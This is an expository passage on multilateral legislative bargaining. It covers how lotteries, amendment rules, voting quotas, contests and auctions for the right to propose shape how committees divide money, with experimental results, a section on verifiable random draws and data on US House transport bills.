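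A committee that draws its proposers late could avoid this by letting each decision expire. If every budget started from a fallback of zero for everyone, and the committee drew a new proposer whenever a vote failed, members would again have a chance of proposing later and could demand a share of the budget for giving it up. In a group of five with a δ of 0.9, the proposer's share would return to 0.64.

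### Forces towards sharing

The equilibrium rests on the assumption that members value each extra unit of money equally. If they value the first units more than later ones, they would all prefer a steady fifth of the money to a one-in-five chance of all of it, but the equilibrium can still survive. Kalandrakis derives exact conditions for this when members have equal chances of proposing and policies must leave at least two of the five with nothing. With a δ of 0.9, his conditions imply that the equilibrium survives if satisfaction rises with the square root of a member's share, which makes half the money worth 71 percent as much as all of it. It fails if satisfaction rises with the fourth root, which makes half worth 84 percent as much. A proposer then prefers to form a coalition that divides the money more evenly.

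Kalandrakis doesn't rule out other equilibria, and he notes that Epple and Riordan (1987) found at least two radically different patterns of division in a similar game with three players taking turns. The outcome also depends on the kind of policy. Baron (1996) studied policies on a single line, like the school budgets, and found that they converge to what the median member wants when each decision becomes the next fallback. A member at either extreme can't pay the median member for her vote, so no one corresponds to the colleague who votes yes in return for nothing.

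Battaglini and Palfrey (2012) ran the first experiment on dividing money in this way, with three-member committees. According to the survey *Legislative Bargaining Experiments*, two of their three versions allowed only a short list of divisions. In one, an equal split would beat every alternative in a head-to-head vote, and in the other it would lose to every alternative. The theory's predictions were most accurate in the version where an equal split always loses. In the third version, which allowed almost any division, students often divided the money equally, which the theory does not predict. Assuming that each additional dollar is worth less to a person than the last brought the predictions closer to the results.

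Baron, Bowen and Nunnari (2017) added conversation to the unrestricted version. When students could not talk, one member almost never took everything, and fewer than a third of divisions left anyone out. That share rose to nearly half when students could talk privately and fell to almost none when they could talk only in public. Private talk worked against equal sharing, as it did in one-time bargaining under majority rule. Coalitions also formed more often and lasted longer when students could talk.

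The proposer's advantage also changes when one member has a veto. Nunnari (2019) found that most divisions gave a share to the veto holder and at most one colleague, and that the veto holder's share gradually grew. A policy that gave her most of the money tended to stay in force. Drawing a new proposer each time can't remove such a policy, because every proposal needs her consent.

Agranov, Cotton and Tergiman (2020) provide more direct evidence about the lottery. They had committees of students divide money repeatedly, without carrying over the fallback. In one version, a random draw picked a new proposer every round. In the other, a proposer stayed on as long as a majority supported her. Stationary theory predicts the same outcomes in both, because members who ignore the past have no reason to reward anyone by keeping her in power. But the students did reward each other, and proposers who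 could keep the role held it for long stretches and took more than their colleagues. About half of their coalitions left someone out, usually with the same partners receiving similar shares from round to round. With a random draw, most divisions were equal splits among everyone.

The lottery limited proposal power much more in this experiment than stationary theory predicts, because it prevented a proposer from using her position to secure another term. It is less clear whether a lottery would have as large an effect when past decisions remain in force, since nobody in the Battaglini and Palfrey experiment could keep the proposer's role.

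### The last word in a session

Legislatures also revise a bill several times before it takes effect. In a model by Bernheim, Rangel and Rayo (2006), each proposal that wins a vote becomes the new default, the policy that will take effect at the end of the session unless a later proposal replaces it. They proved that the last proposer can pass her favourite policy under fairly weak conditions. When members are dividing benefits, she gets all or almost all of them.

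If the group keeps revising its decision until a final round, the last proposer in a rotation takes everything, provided the number of rounds is fixed and everyone knows both that number and the order of proposers in advance. Earlier winners cannot protect what they have passed, because nobody gets paid until the last proposer has had her turn. If the first successful proposal ends the bargaining instead, the first in line takes everything, as the last section showed. Drawing the order by lot at the start of the session would give everyone the same chance of the final place, but would not make that place any less valuable.

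Diermeier and Fong study bargaining without a known last round. Their legislature has a single permanent proposer, who can keep reopening the question until she no longer wants to change the result. After each round, there is a small chance that the session will end unexpectedly. Suppose she and two other members are dividing six indivisible dollars, and the default gives her $1, the second member $2 and the third $3.

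With only one vote, the proposer would propose 4 dollars for herself, 2 for the second member and 0 for the third, and the second member would accept because she keeps her 2 dollars. When the proposer can return to the question, the second member should refuse, because once the third member has nothing, the proposer can use the third member's vote to take all six dollars. The second member can therefore keep her 2 dollars only if the third member keeps enough to make that member's vote expensive. As a result, each member gets 2 dollars. With five members and ten dollars, the proposer may get only 4 dollars for the same reason, whereas a single vote would have given her 7.

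This permanent proposer does far worse than the one in Kalandrakis's model, although both can keep making proposals, because people are paid at different times in the two models. Kalandrakis's proposer immediately pays two colleagues for letting her take everything later. In Diermeier and Fong's legislature, nobody receives anything until the session ends, so the proposer can withdraw a payment before the voter collects it. Voters know this, so they protect each other out of self-interest.

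But this protection is not guaranteed, because the same game has other equilibria in which the proposer picks her partners at random and passes a series of proposals that eventually give her almost everything. Diermeier and Fong find that these equilibria disappear if the legislature must first decide whether to put the question on the agenda.

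## Does a right to amend do more than a lottery for the proposer?

Under a closed rule, a member whom the proposer leaves out can only vote no. The open rule in Baron and Ferejohn's model also gives her a chance to replace the proposal.

After each proposal, a second draw picks another member, who can either call a vote or offer a rival division. If she calls a vote and the proposal fails, the group starts over with a new proposer. If she offers a rival, the group votes between the two, and the winner goes into the next round, where another draw picks who may call a vote or amend again. Each new round takes time, so the sum shrinks by the discount factor.

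Under an open rule, the proposer writes her proposal without knowing whether the second draw will pick a supporter or someone she left out. If she satisfies only a few colleagues, she keeps more but runs a higher risk of an amendment. She must also offer each of them more than under a closed rule, because anyone who calls the vote gives up the chance to make their own proposal.

### Three members and two draws

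Suppose A, B and C divide one unit by majority vote, δ is 0.9, and A makes the first proposal, which gives a share to B and nothing to C. If the second draw picks B, she calls the vote and the proposal passes. If it picks C, she proposes an amendment that swaps her share with A's, so that C gets the large share and A gets nothing. B's share is the same in both versions, and the model assumes that indifferent members vote for the amendment, so C's version wins. These swaps are the simplest amendments that Britz and Gersbach (2026) consider in *Open Rule Legislative Bargaining*.

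Let V be what a member can expect when her proposal is on the table and the second draw has yet to take place. If B amended the proposal, she would be in A's position one round later, so A has to offer her δV to call the vote. That leaves A with 1 − δV. C has a one-half chance of taking over the proposal, so her position is worth δV/2. If C does take over, A ends up in the position C was in, one round later. Therefore

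V = ½(1 − δV) + ½ × δ × (δV/2), which gives V = 2/(4 + 2δ − δ²).

When δ is 0.9, V is about 0.40, so A offers B 0.36 and keeps 0.64 if the proposal passes. Under a closed rule, she would keep 0.70 for certain.

A could avoid the risk by offering 0.36 to both colleagues, but she would then keep only 0.28. She does better by gambling.

If δ were 0.5, the proposer would offer both colleagues enough to guarantee a vote. In equilibrium, she keeps 0.50 and gives each colleague 0.25, which is just enough for either of them to call the vote. If she gave 0.25 to B and nothing to C, she would have a one-half chance of keeping 0.75 and a one-half chance of facing an amendment that gave her 0.25 a round later, worth 0.125 now. Her expected payoff would be about 0.44, less than the 0.50 she can have for certain.

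With the higher δ, the right to amend lowers A's expected payoff much more than it equalizes the final division. Her expected payoff falls from 0.70 to 0.40, and C's rises from 0 to 0.18. But the member whose proposal passes still keeps 0.64, and another member still gets nothing. The group also loses about 9 percent of the total value to delay.

### Voting yes without calling the vote

Baron and Ferejohn assumed that a member who would vote for a proposal would also be willing to call the vote on it. They predicted that if members were patient, a proposer would satisfy half of her colleagues. Each proposal would then have a 50% chance of reaching a vote, and agreement would take one extra round on average.

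Britz and Gersbach drop that assumption. A member with the right to amend compares the proposal with what she could get by writing her own. Once somebody has called the vote, she can no longer amend it, and voting no would only lead to a new draw in which she would be no more likely than anyone else to propose. She may therefore vote for a proposal that she would have amended if she'd had the chance.

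The proposer therefore offers a larger share to a few members so that they will call the vote, a smaller share to just enough others to complete a majority, and nothing to the rest.

In a legislature of 51 very patient members, the proposer keeps about 0.27 of the total. She gives 0.054 to each of seven colleagues, 0.020 to each of eighteen more, and nothing to the other 25. Only the seven would call the vote, so each proposal has a 14 percent chance of reaching a vote, and agreement takes about six extra rounds on average. If all 25 of her supporters had to be willing to call the vote, she would keep only 0.056 by the same equations.

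The proposer stops at seven because adding an eighth such colleague would lower her expected payoff. Raising his offer from 0.020 to 0.054 would reduce her share by 0.034 whenever her proposal passed, which would happen 16 percent of the time, so her expected loss would be about 0.0055. The higher offer would also raise her chance of getting a vote on the proposal by two percentage points. Getting a vote is worth about 0.25 more to her than facing an amendment, so her expected gain would be only about 0.0050.

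When members are very patient, the proposer does best to offer the larger share to a number of colleagues close to the square root of the group's size. Larger legislatures therefore take longer to agree. With 501 members, 22 colleagues would call the vote and agreement would take about 22 extra rounds. With seven members or fewer, the proposer still satisfies half of her colleagues, as Baron and Ferejohn predicted.

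Impatience changes the proposer's choice, as the table shows for 51 members. The row for a δ of 0.9, the value used in earlier examples, is calculated from Britz and Gersbach's formulas.

| δ | Proposer keeps, closed rule | Proposer keeps, open rule | Colleagues who would call the vote | Average extra rounds | Value lost to delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 50 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.47 | 10 | 4 | 67% |
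| 0.9 | 0.56 | 0.34 | 8 | 5.25 | 34% |
| Close to 1 | 0.51 | 0.27 | 7 | 6.1 | Close to 0% |

When δ is 0.5, the open rule makes everyone worse off. Even a member who has just lost the first draw expects slightly less than under a closed rule (0.0047 against 0.0049), although the proposer takes a much smaller share. The delay does little harm in the last row only because the members there are very patient.

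These predictions depend on how amenders rearrange the shares. Primo (2007), in *A comment on Baron and Ferejohn (1989)*, shows that amenders can choose their partners in several ways, each supporting an equilibrium with slightly different payoffs. For example, an amender need not start with the members who were offered least. Britz and Gersbach study amendments that keep the same set of shares but assign them to different people. They first let each amendment replace the proposal automatically, then show that their equilibria survive when members vote between the amendment and the proposal. They don't rule out other stationary equilibria.

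They suggest that a large legislature could have a small, representative committee divide the money under an open rule, and then vote on the result in the full chamber under a closed rule. In a committee of seven very patient members, the proposer would keep about 0.32 of the money, and agreement would take one extra round on average. This seems to work only if each committee member's share benefits the legislators she represents. Otherwise, the committee would also have to buy votes in the full chamber, and these figures would no longer apply.

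### Students under both rules

The $25 experiment by Frechette and colleagues compared the two rules. Forty students in Pittsburgh took part, half under each rule, in groups of five that played up to 15 games. With a δ of 0.8, the theory predicted that proposers would leave out two members under either rule, but would have to offer each partner $6 under the open rule instead of $4.

The table compares these predictions with the last five games.

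| | Closed, predicted | Closed, observed | Open, predicted | Open, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount proposers asked for | $17 | $9–10 | $13 | $6–7 |
| Proposals giving two members almost nothing | 100% | 65% | 100% | 4% |
| Games ending in round one | 100% | 100% | 50% | 87% |

Students shared the money more widely under the open rule, as expected, but went much further than the theory predicts. In the last five games, 44 percent of their proposals left out only one member, and another 40 percent gave everyone at least $4. These broad coalitions also explain why there was so little delay, since few members had a reason to amend. If later rounds failed as often as the first did in those games, delay would cost about 3 percent of the money, against a predicted 17 percent. This estimate is rough because it rests on two failures in 15 games. Over all the games, about a quarter did not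 end in round one, which would imply a loss of about 6 percent.

The students mostly judged an offer by whether it gave them about $5, an equal share of the pot. Under the closed rule, they often rejected offers of just over $4, which in theory they should accept. Under the open rule, they accepted every offer of $5 or more, although in theory they should have held out for $6. The right to amend therefore made proposers include more people, but it didn't raise the price of each supporter in the way the theory predicts.

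This was sensible given the amounts that proposers were comfortable asking for. Frechette and colleagues estimate that equal splits and proposals leaving out one person earned proposers just over $6 on average. Leaving out two people earned about $5 at the amounts such proposers asked for under the open rule, and about $6 at the larger amounts common under the closed rule.

A proposer might have done better by claiming more, for example by keeping $15 and giving $5 to each of two colleagues. If students had treated this like other offers of $5, she would have had nearly a one-half chance of keeping the $15. She would then have earned about $7.35 on average, even if she got nothing whenever someone else amended the proposal.

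More practice might teach proposers to take that risk. In a second experiment under the closed rule, Frechette and colleagues extended play to 25 games and added a graduate student who followed a script of increasingly greedy proposals. They told the other players that one member was following a computer algorithm, but not who it was or how the algorithm worked. By the last three games, proposers were asking for an average of about $12. But three proposals at or close to the theoretical division all failed, so there seemed to be a limit to what voters would accept. The researchers did not run a similar test under the open rule.

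The experiment can't settle whether Baron and Ferejohn or Britz and Gersbach are right, because their predictions for groups of five are almost the same. Baron and Ferejohn predict 52 percent for the proposer, and Britz and Gersbach predict 51. Testing the difference with very patient players would require groups of at least nine.

### When everyone knows who may amend

In the games above, proposers shared because their proposal might be amended and they didn't know who would get the chance to do it. If they do know, they can concentrate on satisfying that member. Ali and colleagues analyse this case. Under a closed rule, early notice of the next proposer would give the current proposer everything.

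Their theorem requires more than knowing who will propose next. In every round, members must know who will be able to amend next if an amendment wins, and who will propose and be able to amend if the current proposal fails in the final vote. (The paper's introduction describes the condition in terms of how many members the group can rule out as the next proposer, but the theorem assumes this fuller knowledge.)

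Suppose A is the proposer and everyone knows that B may amend. Let x be the share that a proposer keeps. If B replaces the proposal with her own, she can expect x one round later, so she will call the vote for δx. A keeps the rest, which means that x = 1 − δx, or

x = 1/(1 + δ).

With a δ of 0.9, A keeps 0.53 and B gets 0.47. In a group of five, A still needs a third vote, but she can get it without offering a share. At least one of the other three will neither propose nor be able to amend in the next round, so that member gains nothing by voting no.

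This is the same division that two people bargaining alone would reach by taking turns making offers. Agreement is immediate, but three of the five members get nothing. Compared with a closed rule and early notice, the right to amend moves almost half of the money from the proposer to a single colleague.

### Requiring several members to agree to a vote

Ali and colleagues propose a way to spread the money more widely. The group names several possible amenders instead of one, and they take turns deciding whether to call a vote or offer an amendment. The proposal goes to a vote only if all of them agree to call one.

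Each of these members could take over as proposer by offering an amendment, so each requires δx. If there are k of them, the proposer keeps 1/(1 + kδ) and gives each of them δ/(1 + kδ). In a group of five with a δ of 0.9, the shares are as follows.

| Members who must agree to a vote | Proposer keeps | Each of them gets | Members who get nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 2 |
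| 3 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0 |

The shares become nearly equal only if every colleague must agree and members are patient. If all four colleagues must agree but δ is 0.5, the proposer would keep one third and each of the others one sixth.

Under this procedure, a majority can still pass the proposal, but each colleague has something like a veto over whether it reaches a vote. This limits the proposer even more than a unanimity rule with a late draw, under which she would keep 0.28. A member who amends a proposal here writes the next one herself, while a member who blocks one under unanimity has only a one-in-five chance of doing so. The theory predicts no delay under either rule, but students in the unanimity experiments often held out for more.

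### Limits on what an amendment may change

All of this assumes that an amendment can replace the entire proposal. But many legislatures have germaneness rules, which require an amendment to stay close to the bill it changes. In the US House of Representatives, for example, an amendment may not introduce a new subject or change the bill's fundamental purpose. Ali and colleagues report that three-quarters of US state legislatures also require amendments to be germane, while the US Senate does not.

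To model such a rule, they add up the changes an amendment makes to members' shares, counting gains and losses alike, and cap the total at ε. If ε is 0.2, an amendment can take at most 0.1 from the proposer, because giving that money to somebody else uses up the other 0.1. Later amendments must also stay within this distance of the original proposal, so a series of small changes can't undo it.

Even if all the other members must agree to a vote, there is then an equilibrium in which the first proposer keeps 1 − ε/2 after one round of delay. If ε is 0.2, she keeps 90 percent of the sum, compared with about 22 percent in a group of five without the limit. The theorem shows only that such an equilibrium exists, so there may be others in which she keeps less.

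Ali and colleagues conclude that the Senate's procedures limit proposal power better than the House's, which I think goes a little too far. The limit they model applies to amounts of money, but the House's germaneness rule mostly concerns a bill's subject and method. An amendment could move a road grant from one district to another, changing the shares completely, and still be on the same subject. A germaneness rule seems more likely to protect the proposer when the bill names particular projects and the other members want something of a different kind. Ali and colleagues acknowledge that other ways of modelling the rule might give different results.

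### What the second draw costs

With five members, a majority rule and a discount factor (δ) of 0.9, Britz and Gersbach's formulas imply that adding a random amender to a late draw reduces the successful proposer's share from 0.64 to 0.46. Each of her two partners gets 0.27 instead of 0.18, and the other two members still get nothing. Before the first draw, each member's expected share is about 0.18 instead of 0.20, because delay wastes 9 percent of the money. The lottery had already made expected shares equal, so the only benefit of adding the amender is a more even final division.

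A group could get a similar reduction, in theory without delay, by requiring four votes under a closed rule. The proposer would again keep 0.46, and only one member would get nothing. But a higher quota gives each member more power to block an agreement, and the students' behaviour under unanimity suggests that some would use that power.

The Pittsburgh results make the right to amend look more attractive, since students shared the money with more people than the theory predicted and lost little to delay. For a committee of five, that wider sharing could be well worth an extra draw. The right would be much harder to justify in a legislature of 51 with a δ of 0.9 if members behaved as the theory predicts, because they would lose about a third of the money's value to delay.

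## Who controls the draw, and can the right to propose be bought?

In the draws described so far, members could do nothing to improve their odds. In practice, somebody sets the odds and runs the draw, and members have good reason to influence that person. With five members, a majority rule and a δ of 0.9, the winner of a late draw keeps 0.64 of the total. Each other member has a one-half chance of receiving 0.18, for an expected share of 0.09. Winning the draw therefore adds 0.55 of the total to a member's expected share.

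### Spending effort to be chosen

*Proposal power and majority rule in multilateral bargaining with costly recognition* (Yildirim 2007) replaces the fixed odds with a contest. Before each round, all members simultaneously choose how much effort to put into being chosen to propose. A country might lobby others to support its proposal, or a party to a dispute might hire experts to persuade the mediator. Nobody gets this effort back, and if a proposal fails, everyone competes again.

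In the simplest version, a member's chance of proposing equals her share of the group's total spending. If all n members are identical and each spends x, each proposes 1/n of the time. The payments for votes cancel out as they do in an ordinary lottery, so each member's expected payoff, net of her spending, is v = 1/n − x.

How much she spends depends on the prize, P, which is the difference between what she keeps as proposer and what she can expect when someone else proposes. As proposer, she pays δv to each of q − 1 colleagues. Otherwise, she has a (q − 1)/(n − 1) chance of receiving δv herself. The prize is therefore

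P = 1 − (q − 1)δv − [(q − 1)/(n − 1)]δv.

She keeps spending until one more cent would buy only a cent's worth of extra chance. When everyone does this, each member spends

x = P(n − 1)/n².

With five members, a quota of three and a δ of 0.9, the equations give a prize of 0.86. Each member spends about 0.14 and expects a payoff of only 0.06 net of that spending. The table compares three quotas.

| Yes votes needed | Group's total spending | Proposer keeps | Proposer keeps in a free lottery | Each member expects after spending |
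|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.14 |

The members still have equal chances, and nobody knows who will propose next. But the proposer keeps far more than in a free lottery, because anyone who votes no will have to spend on another contest. Under majority rule, this lowers the amount the proposer must offer for a vote from 0.18 to about 0.06. That makes the role more valuable, so members spend more to get it.

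Yildirim proves that a higher quota reduces this waste when members are identical, so unanimity is the best rule in his model. But the model has no delay in equilibrium, and delay was the main drawback of unanimity in experiments.

Under majority rule, being good at lobbying may not raise a member's expected payoff. In one example, three members have a discount factor (δ) of 0.9, and a unit of effort costs them 1, 1.02 and 1.05 respectively. The first member proposes 36 percent of the time and the third only 30 percent, but the others include the first in their coalitions less often. As a result, all three have the same expected payoff, 0.159 of the total, and the contest to propose uses up about half of the total.

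### Selling the role to the highest bidder

In that contest, the biggest spender can still lose the draw. Ali (2015), in *Recognition for sale*, replaces the draw with an all-pay auction, in which the highest bidder wins the right to propose and the losers pay their bids too. It is as if the chair accepted bribes from everyone and called on whoever paid the most.

Under any voting rule that gives nobody a veto, the first proposer then takes everything. The argument starts from a known property of all-pay auctions: competition leaves at most one bidder better off than if she were certain to lose. Suppose a member expects W before each auction. If she loses today's, she can get at most δW for her vote. If bidding leaves her no better off than losing, W can't be more than δW, so W must be zero. This is true of at least n − 1 members, so the proposer can get all the votes she needs for nothing.

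Early notice of the next proposer had the same effect, but here nobody can rule anyone out as the next proposer. Choosing the proposer late therefore does not limit proposal power if the role can be bought.

When members are identical, their expected bids add up to the whole sum being divided. A unanimity rule does not help them, because each member expects nothing from the next auction and so will agree to get nothing now.

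Unanimity helps a member who can bid more cheaply than the others. Suppose bidding costs her 20 percent less, perhaps because she knows the chair. Without a veto, she expects 0.20 after paying her bids, and everyone else expects nothing. Under unanimity, with a δ of 0.9, she expects 0.71 according to Ali's equations. A rival who won the auction would have to pay her 0.64 for her vote, so rivals have little reason to bid. Her expected payoff approaches the whole sum as the time between rounds shrinks.

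Unanimity therefore protects everyone in Yildirim's contest but only the strongest bidder in this auction. A group that suspects its chair of selling the right to propose would do better to stop letting the chair choose the proposer than to require more votes to pass a proposal.

Competition for the role can also be useful, since executives who want to lead a firm may improve its results. In *Orchestrating Organizational Politics*, Fu, Wu and Zhu (2024) consider an organiser who values such effort and can set both the quota and the contest's rules, including handicaps for stronger competitors. The best quota is one vote, the proposer's own, because the winner can then keep the whole sum. In the five-member example above, total spending would rise to 0.80.

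This reverses Yildirim's ranking of the voting rules because effort now counts as a benefit. Fu and colleagues show that a one-vote rule remains optimal even if the organiser's only aim is to give members equal chances of proposing, since she can adjust the handicaps to achieve that. But a group that cares how equally the money is divided should not adopt her rule, because she does not take that into account.

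### Students who competed to propose

*Competing for Proposal Rights* (Baranski and Reuben, 2023) reports an experiment on a contest for the right to propose, with 240 participants in Bogotá. Groups of three divided 320 tokens, with a 15 percent risk of losing everything after each failed proposal. Before bargaining, each participant received 100 tokens and had to spend between 10 and 100 of them on a chance of proposing. In some groups this spending set the odds of proposing in every round, and in others only in the first.

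| Voting rule | Rounds affected by spending | Predicted average spending | Average spending in games 6–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | All | 40 | 32 |
| Unanimity | All | 71 | 18 |
| Majority | First only | 66 | 31 |
| Unanimity | First only | 11 | 21 |

According to the theory, if the odds of proposing last into later rounds, members should be less willing to spend to raise their own odds under majority rule, because a proposer would have to offer them more for their vote, but more willing under unanimity.

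Participants ignored this distinction. They spent an average of 32 tokens under majority rule and 24 under unanimity, and how long the odds lasted made no detectable difference. The gap between the voting rules was about as large in a version with only one round, where theory predicts no gap. Baranski and Reuben conclude that people probably think about little beyond the current vote. The same pattern appeared among 216 participants in Valencia.

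Groups under unanimity rule spent less in the contest for the right to propose than groups under majority rule, but they lost more in the bargaining. Their first proposal failed 58 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent under majority rule. By the second half of the experiment, groups wasted about the same amount under both rules.

The right to propose was hardly worth what participants paid for it. Under majority rule, proposers kept about 38 percent of the tokens, or 122, which left an average of 99 for each colleague. By the formula above, the best amount to spend on a prize of about 22 tokens is 5, less than the required minimum. This comparison somewhat overstates how much participants overspent, because proposers tended to give more to colleagues who had spent more. But Kim and Kim (2020), in *Multilateral Bargaining with Proposer Selection Contest*, also found that people spent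 too much on winning the role, given how little proposers took. Competition for the role may be costly even if proposal power turns out to be small, as in the Amsterdam experiment, where students paid for a better chance even when it earned them less.

### Handing a chance to a leader

Members can also give away their right to propose. Choate, Weymark and Wiseman (2018), in *Legislative Bargaining and Partisan Delegation*, study three legislators, two of whom belong to the same party. Each partisan values a dollar for the other at a fraction α of a dollar for herself. If the partisans act independently, each of the three legislators proposes with probability 1/3. If one partisan gives the other her right to propose but keeps her vote, the other becomes leader and proposes with probability π, while the third legislator proposes with probability 1 − π.

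The leader then asks for everything, and the follower votes for it, because she values the leader's share even though she gets no money herself. Both partisans prefer this arrangement only if it meets three conditions:

- The leader's chance π must be greater than 2/3, which is the two partisans' combined chance when they act independently.
- Their attachment α must be greater than 1/(3π − 1), which is always more than one half.
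- They must be impatient enough that δ < 2[(3π − 1)α − 1] / {(1 + α)[π(2 + α) − 2]}.

Suppose π is 0.9 and α is 0.8. The second condition then requires α above 0.59, and the third requires δ below 0.77. If δ is 0.5, the follower's expected payoff, including the value she places on the leader's share, is 0.76 with a leader and 0.71 without one. If δ is 0.9, she expects 0.79 with a leader and 0.82 without, so she keeps her chance to propose. Independence is more attractive to patient partisans because they can demand a larger share from an outsider in return for their votes, and the outsider proposes more often when the partisans have no leader.

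The first condition is the most useful for a lottery. If a leader inherits only her follower's chance, π is exactly 2/3, and delegation is never worthwhile in this model. Choate and colleagues find that it is worthwhile only when the legislature gives leaders a bonus, so a legislature that wants to keep chances spread out should avoid such bonuses. When members have unequal numbers of votes, giving a chance away can be worthwhile for other reasons, as in Montero's donation paradox. Even if transfers were banned, a member who wins the draw could still read out a draft written by her leader or a lobbyist.

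### Voting on the odds

If a group votes on its own recognition rule, somebody has to draft that rule, and the drafter has the same advantage as Romer and Rosenthal's superintendent. Eguia and Shepsle (2012), in *Endogenous agendas and seniority advantage*, model an assembly that picks one legislator to propose each member's chance of being recognized as proposer in the first round of bargaining. If a majority rejects the proposal, every member has an equal chance.

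With five legislators, the drafter gives herself a 60 percent chance of proposing, each of her two most senior colleagues 20 percent, and the other two none. The senior colleagues vote for the rule because equal odds would also have given them 20 percent. In the bargaining that follows, the proposer keeps 0.6 of the money and gives 0.2 to each of two partners. The drafter therefore expects 0.40, the two senior colleagues 0.20 each, and the other two 0.10 each.

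Choosing the drafter of the rule by lot weakens this result but does not eliminate it. If all five legislators have an equal chance of drafting the rule, the two most senior expect 0.24 each and the two most junior 0.16 each.

The drafter could just as well buy the votes of two junior colleagues, and the model has equilibria in which she does. Eguia and Shepsle focus on seniority partly because it is a simple way to pick partners. Seniority also helps incumbents get re-elected, since a district that replaces its legislator sends a newcomer who starts at the bottom. In their main equilibrium, however, only districts whose legislators are at least as senior as the median have a strict reason to re-elect them on this basis.

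A group could protect equal odds by requiring everyone's consent to change them. A junior member would then refuse a rule that cut her expected share from 0.20 to 0.10.

### Keeping the same proposer

A group that likes its current proposer may prefer not to hold a draw. Agranov, Cotton and Tergiman (2016), in *Persistence of Power*, give a fuller account of the repeated-budget experiment described earlier, including a third version. In the first two versions, the group either draws a new proposer for each budget or votes separately on whether to keep the current one. In the third, passing a budget automatically keeps the proposer in place, much as in a parliament where a budget vote is also a vote of confidence. A failed proposal leads to a new draw in all three.

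Each budget is worth 200 tokens and shrinks by a fifth after every failed proposal. There is a 70 percent chance that another budget will follow. In the stationary equilibrium, a proposer pays her partner 53 tokens if a new proposer is drawn for each budget, but 96 if she keeps the role by passing a budget. Members demand more in the second case because a yes vote also gives her control of later budgets. Her expected total is still higher, at about 345 tokens instead of 302.

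Stationary theory predicts that members will always remove the proposer when there is a separate vote, but the 156 students who took part at New York University rarely did.

The table compares the three versions.

| | New draw for each budget | Passing a budget keeps the proposer | Separate vote on the proposer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same proposer for two budgets in a row | 33% | Over 94% | Over 94% |
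| Same proposer for four budgets in a row | 7% | 84% | 92% |
| First proposer's total from four budgets | 273 | 318 | 335 |

An equal share of four budgets would be 267 tokens. The first proposer earned 273 tokens, only 2 percent more than that, when there was a new draw each time, and 335 tokens, 26 percent more, when members could vote to keep her. That difference is statistically significant at the 5 percent level, but the difference between 273 and 318 tokens is not. Each version had only three sessions, so the exact figures are uncertain.

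Students could chat before each proposal, and they often left out a proposer whose proposal had failed. Agranov and colleagues show that members need only remember who last broke the pattern to keep the same proposer and partners in place.

Drawing a new proposer each time removed incumbents but did not break up every alliance. In this version, 28 percent of the budgets that passed immediately were ones that left a member out, and 87 percent of the budgets that followed these exclusions also left someone out. In a group of three, two allies can expect one of them to be drawn two-thirds of the time, so they can share the money between themselves in most budgets without controlling the draw.

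### A draw that anyone can check

Even if the odds are equal and nobody can change them, the person who runs the draw might cheat or leak the result. The draw should be held after the previous vote has closed, and members need a way to check afterwards that it was honest.

One method, called commit-and-reveal, lets the members produce the random number themselves. It uses a cryptographic hash, a function that turns any piece of data into a short fingerprint. Anyone can compute the fingerprint from the data, but nobody can feasibly recover a long secret number from its fingerprint or find a different number with the same one. A group of five could proceed as follows:

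1. Before bargaining begins, the group publishes a list of members numbered from 0 to 4.
2. Before each vote, every member secretly picks a long random number and publishes its fingerprint.
3. If the proposal fails, the members reveal their numbers, and anyone can check them against the fingerprints.
4. The group adds the numbers and divides the total by five. The remainder is the number of the next proposer.

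For example, the numbers 17, 42, 8, 91 and 63 add up to 221, which leaves a remainder of 1 and selects the second person on the list. Numbers this short would not be safe, because someone could try them all until a fingerprint matched. As long as one member picks at random and keeps her number secret, the others cannot predict or control the result.

The weak point is the last member to reveal, who can work out the result before anyone else and, if she dislikes it, claim to have lost her number. If the group then starts over and she reveals honestly the second time, her chance of proposing rises from 20 to 36 percent. In the majority-rule example, that is worth about 9 percent of the money. The group could bar anyone who fails to reveal from the new draw, but she might still spoil a result to help an ally.

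A public randomness beacon avoids this problem because the members contribute nothing to the number. A beacon is a service that publishes new random numbers on a fixed schedule, each with a time stamp and a digital signature. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology designed its beacon to publish 512 random bits every minute, and to link each entry to earlier ones so that later changes to the record would show. The draw then takes four steps:

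1. The group publishes its numbered list in advance and names the beacon it will use.
2. When a proposal fails, the clerk publicly records the time at which the vote closed.
3. The group waits for the first number that the beacon publishes at least five minutes after that time.
4. It divides this number by the number of members and uses the remainder to select the proposer.

Anyone can later look up the number and repeat the division. The five-minute wait prevents the clerk from choosing a closing time to suit a number she has already seen. If members have unequal chances, the group can list 100 tickets instead of five names and give each member one ticket for each percentage point of her chance.

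Members who use a beacon have to trust its operator, who might know a number early or choose it. This risk hardly matters for a small grant committee, but a parliament could reduce it by combining numbers from several independent beacons, or by using one that several organisations run jointly so that none of them can produce the number alone. Five people in the same room don't need a beacon, since they can roll a die on the table after the vote and roll again if it lands on six.

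## What happens in legislatures that draw or rotate their proposers?

Legislatures seldom use a lottery to decide who writes a budget. Parliaments that draw lots mostly do so for bills from ordinary members. The best data on how legislatures divide money come from the US Congress, where committees keep the right to propose for years. Those data show how much a lasting right to propose is worth, which helps in judging what a lottery could change.

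### Who got the road money

Knight (2005), in *Estimating the Value of Proposal Power*, studied two bills in which the House of Representatives divided money for transport projects among members' districts, about $5 billion in 1991 and $8 billion in 1998. Members sent requests to the House's transportation committee, which chose the projects. No member could offer a rival list of projects on the floor, so the procedure was close to a closed rule. In 1998, Representative Lindsey Graham was allowed to propose removing all the projects, and lost by 337 votes to 79.

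The committee's staff also seem to have bought votes much as the model describes. Several members said staff had called to offer them projects in return for their support. Steve Largent of Oklahoma said his office turned down $15 million for projects in Tulsa.

The table shows how the money was divided, in 1998 dollars, according to Knight's 2004 working paper, an earlier version of the article.

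| | 1991 | 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Committee members, out of 435 representatives | 55 | 72 |
| Average for a committee member's district | $54.8 million | $38.5 million |
| Average for any other district | $6.1 million | $13.8 million |
| Other districts that got nothing | 62% | 21% |
| Committee's share of the money | 56% | 36% |

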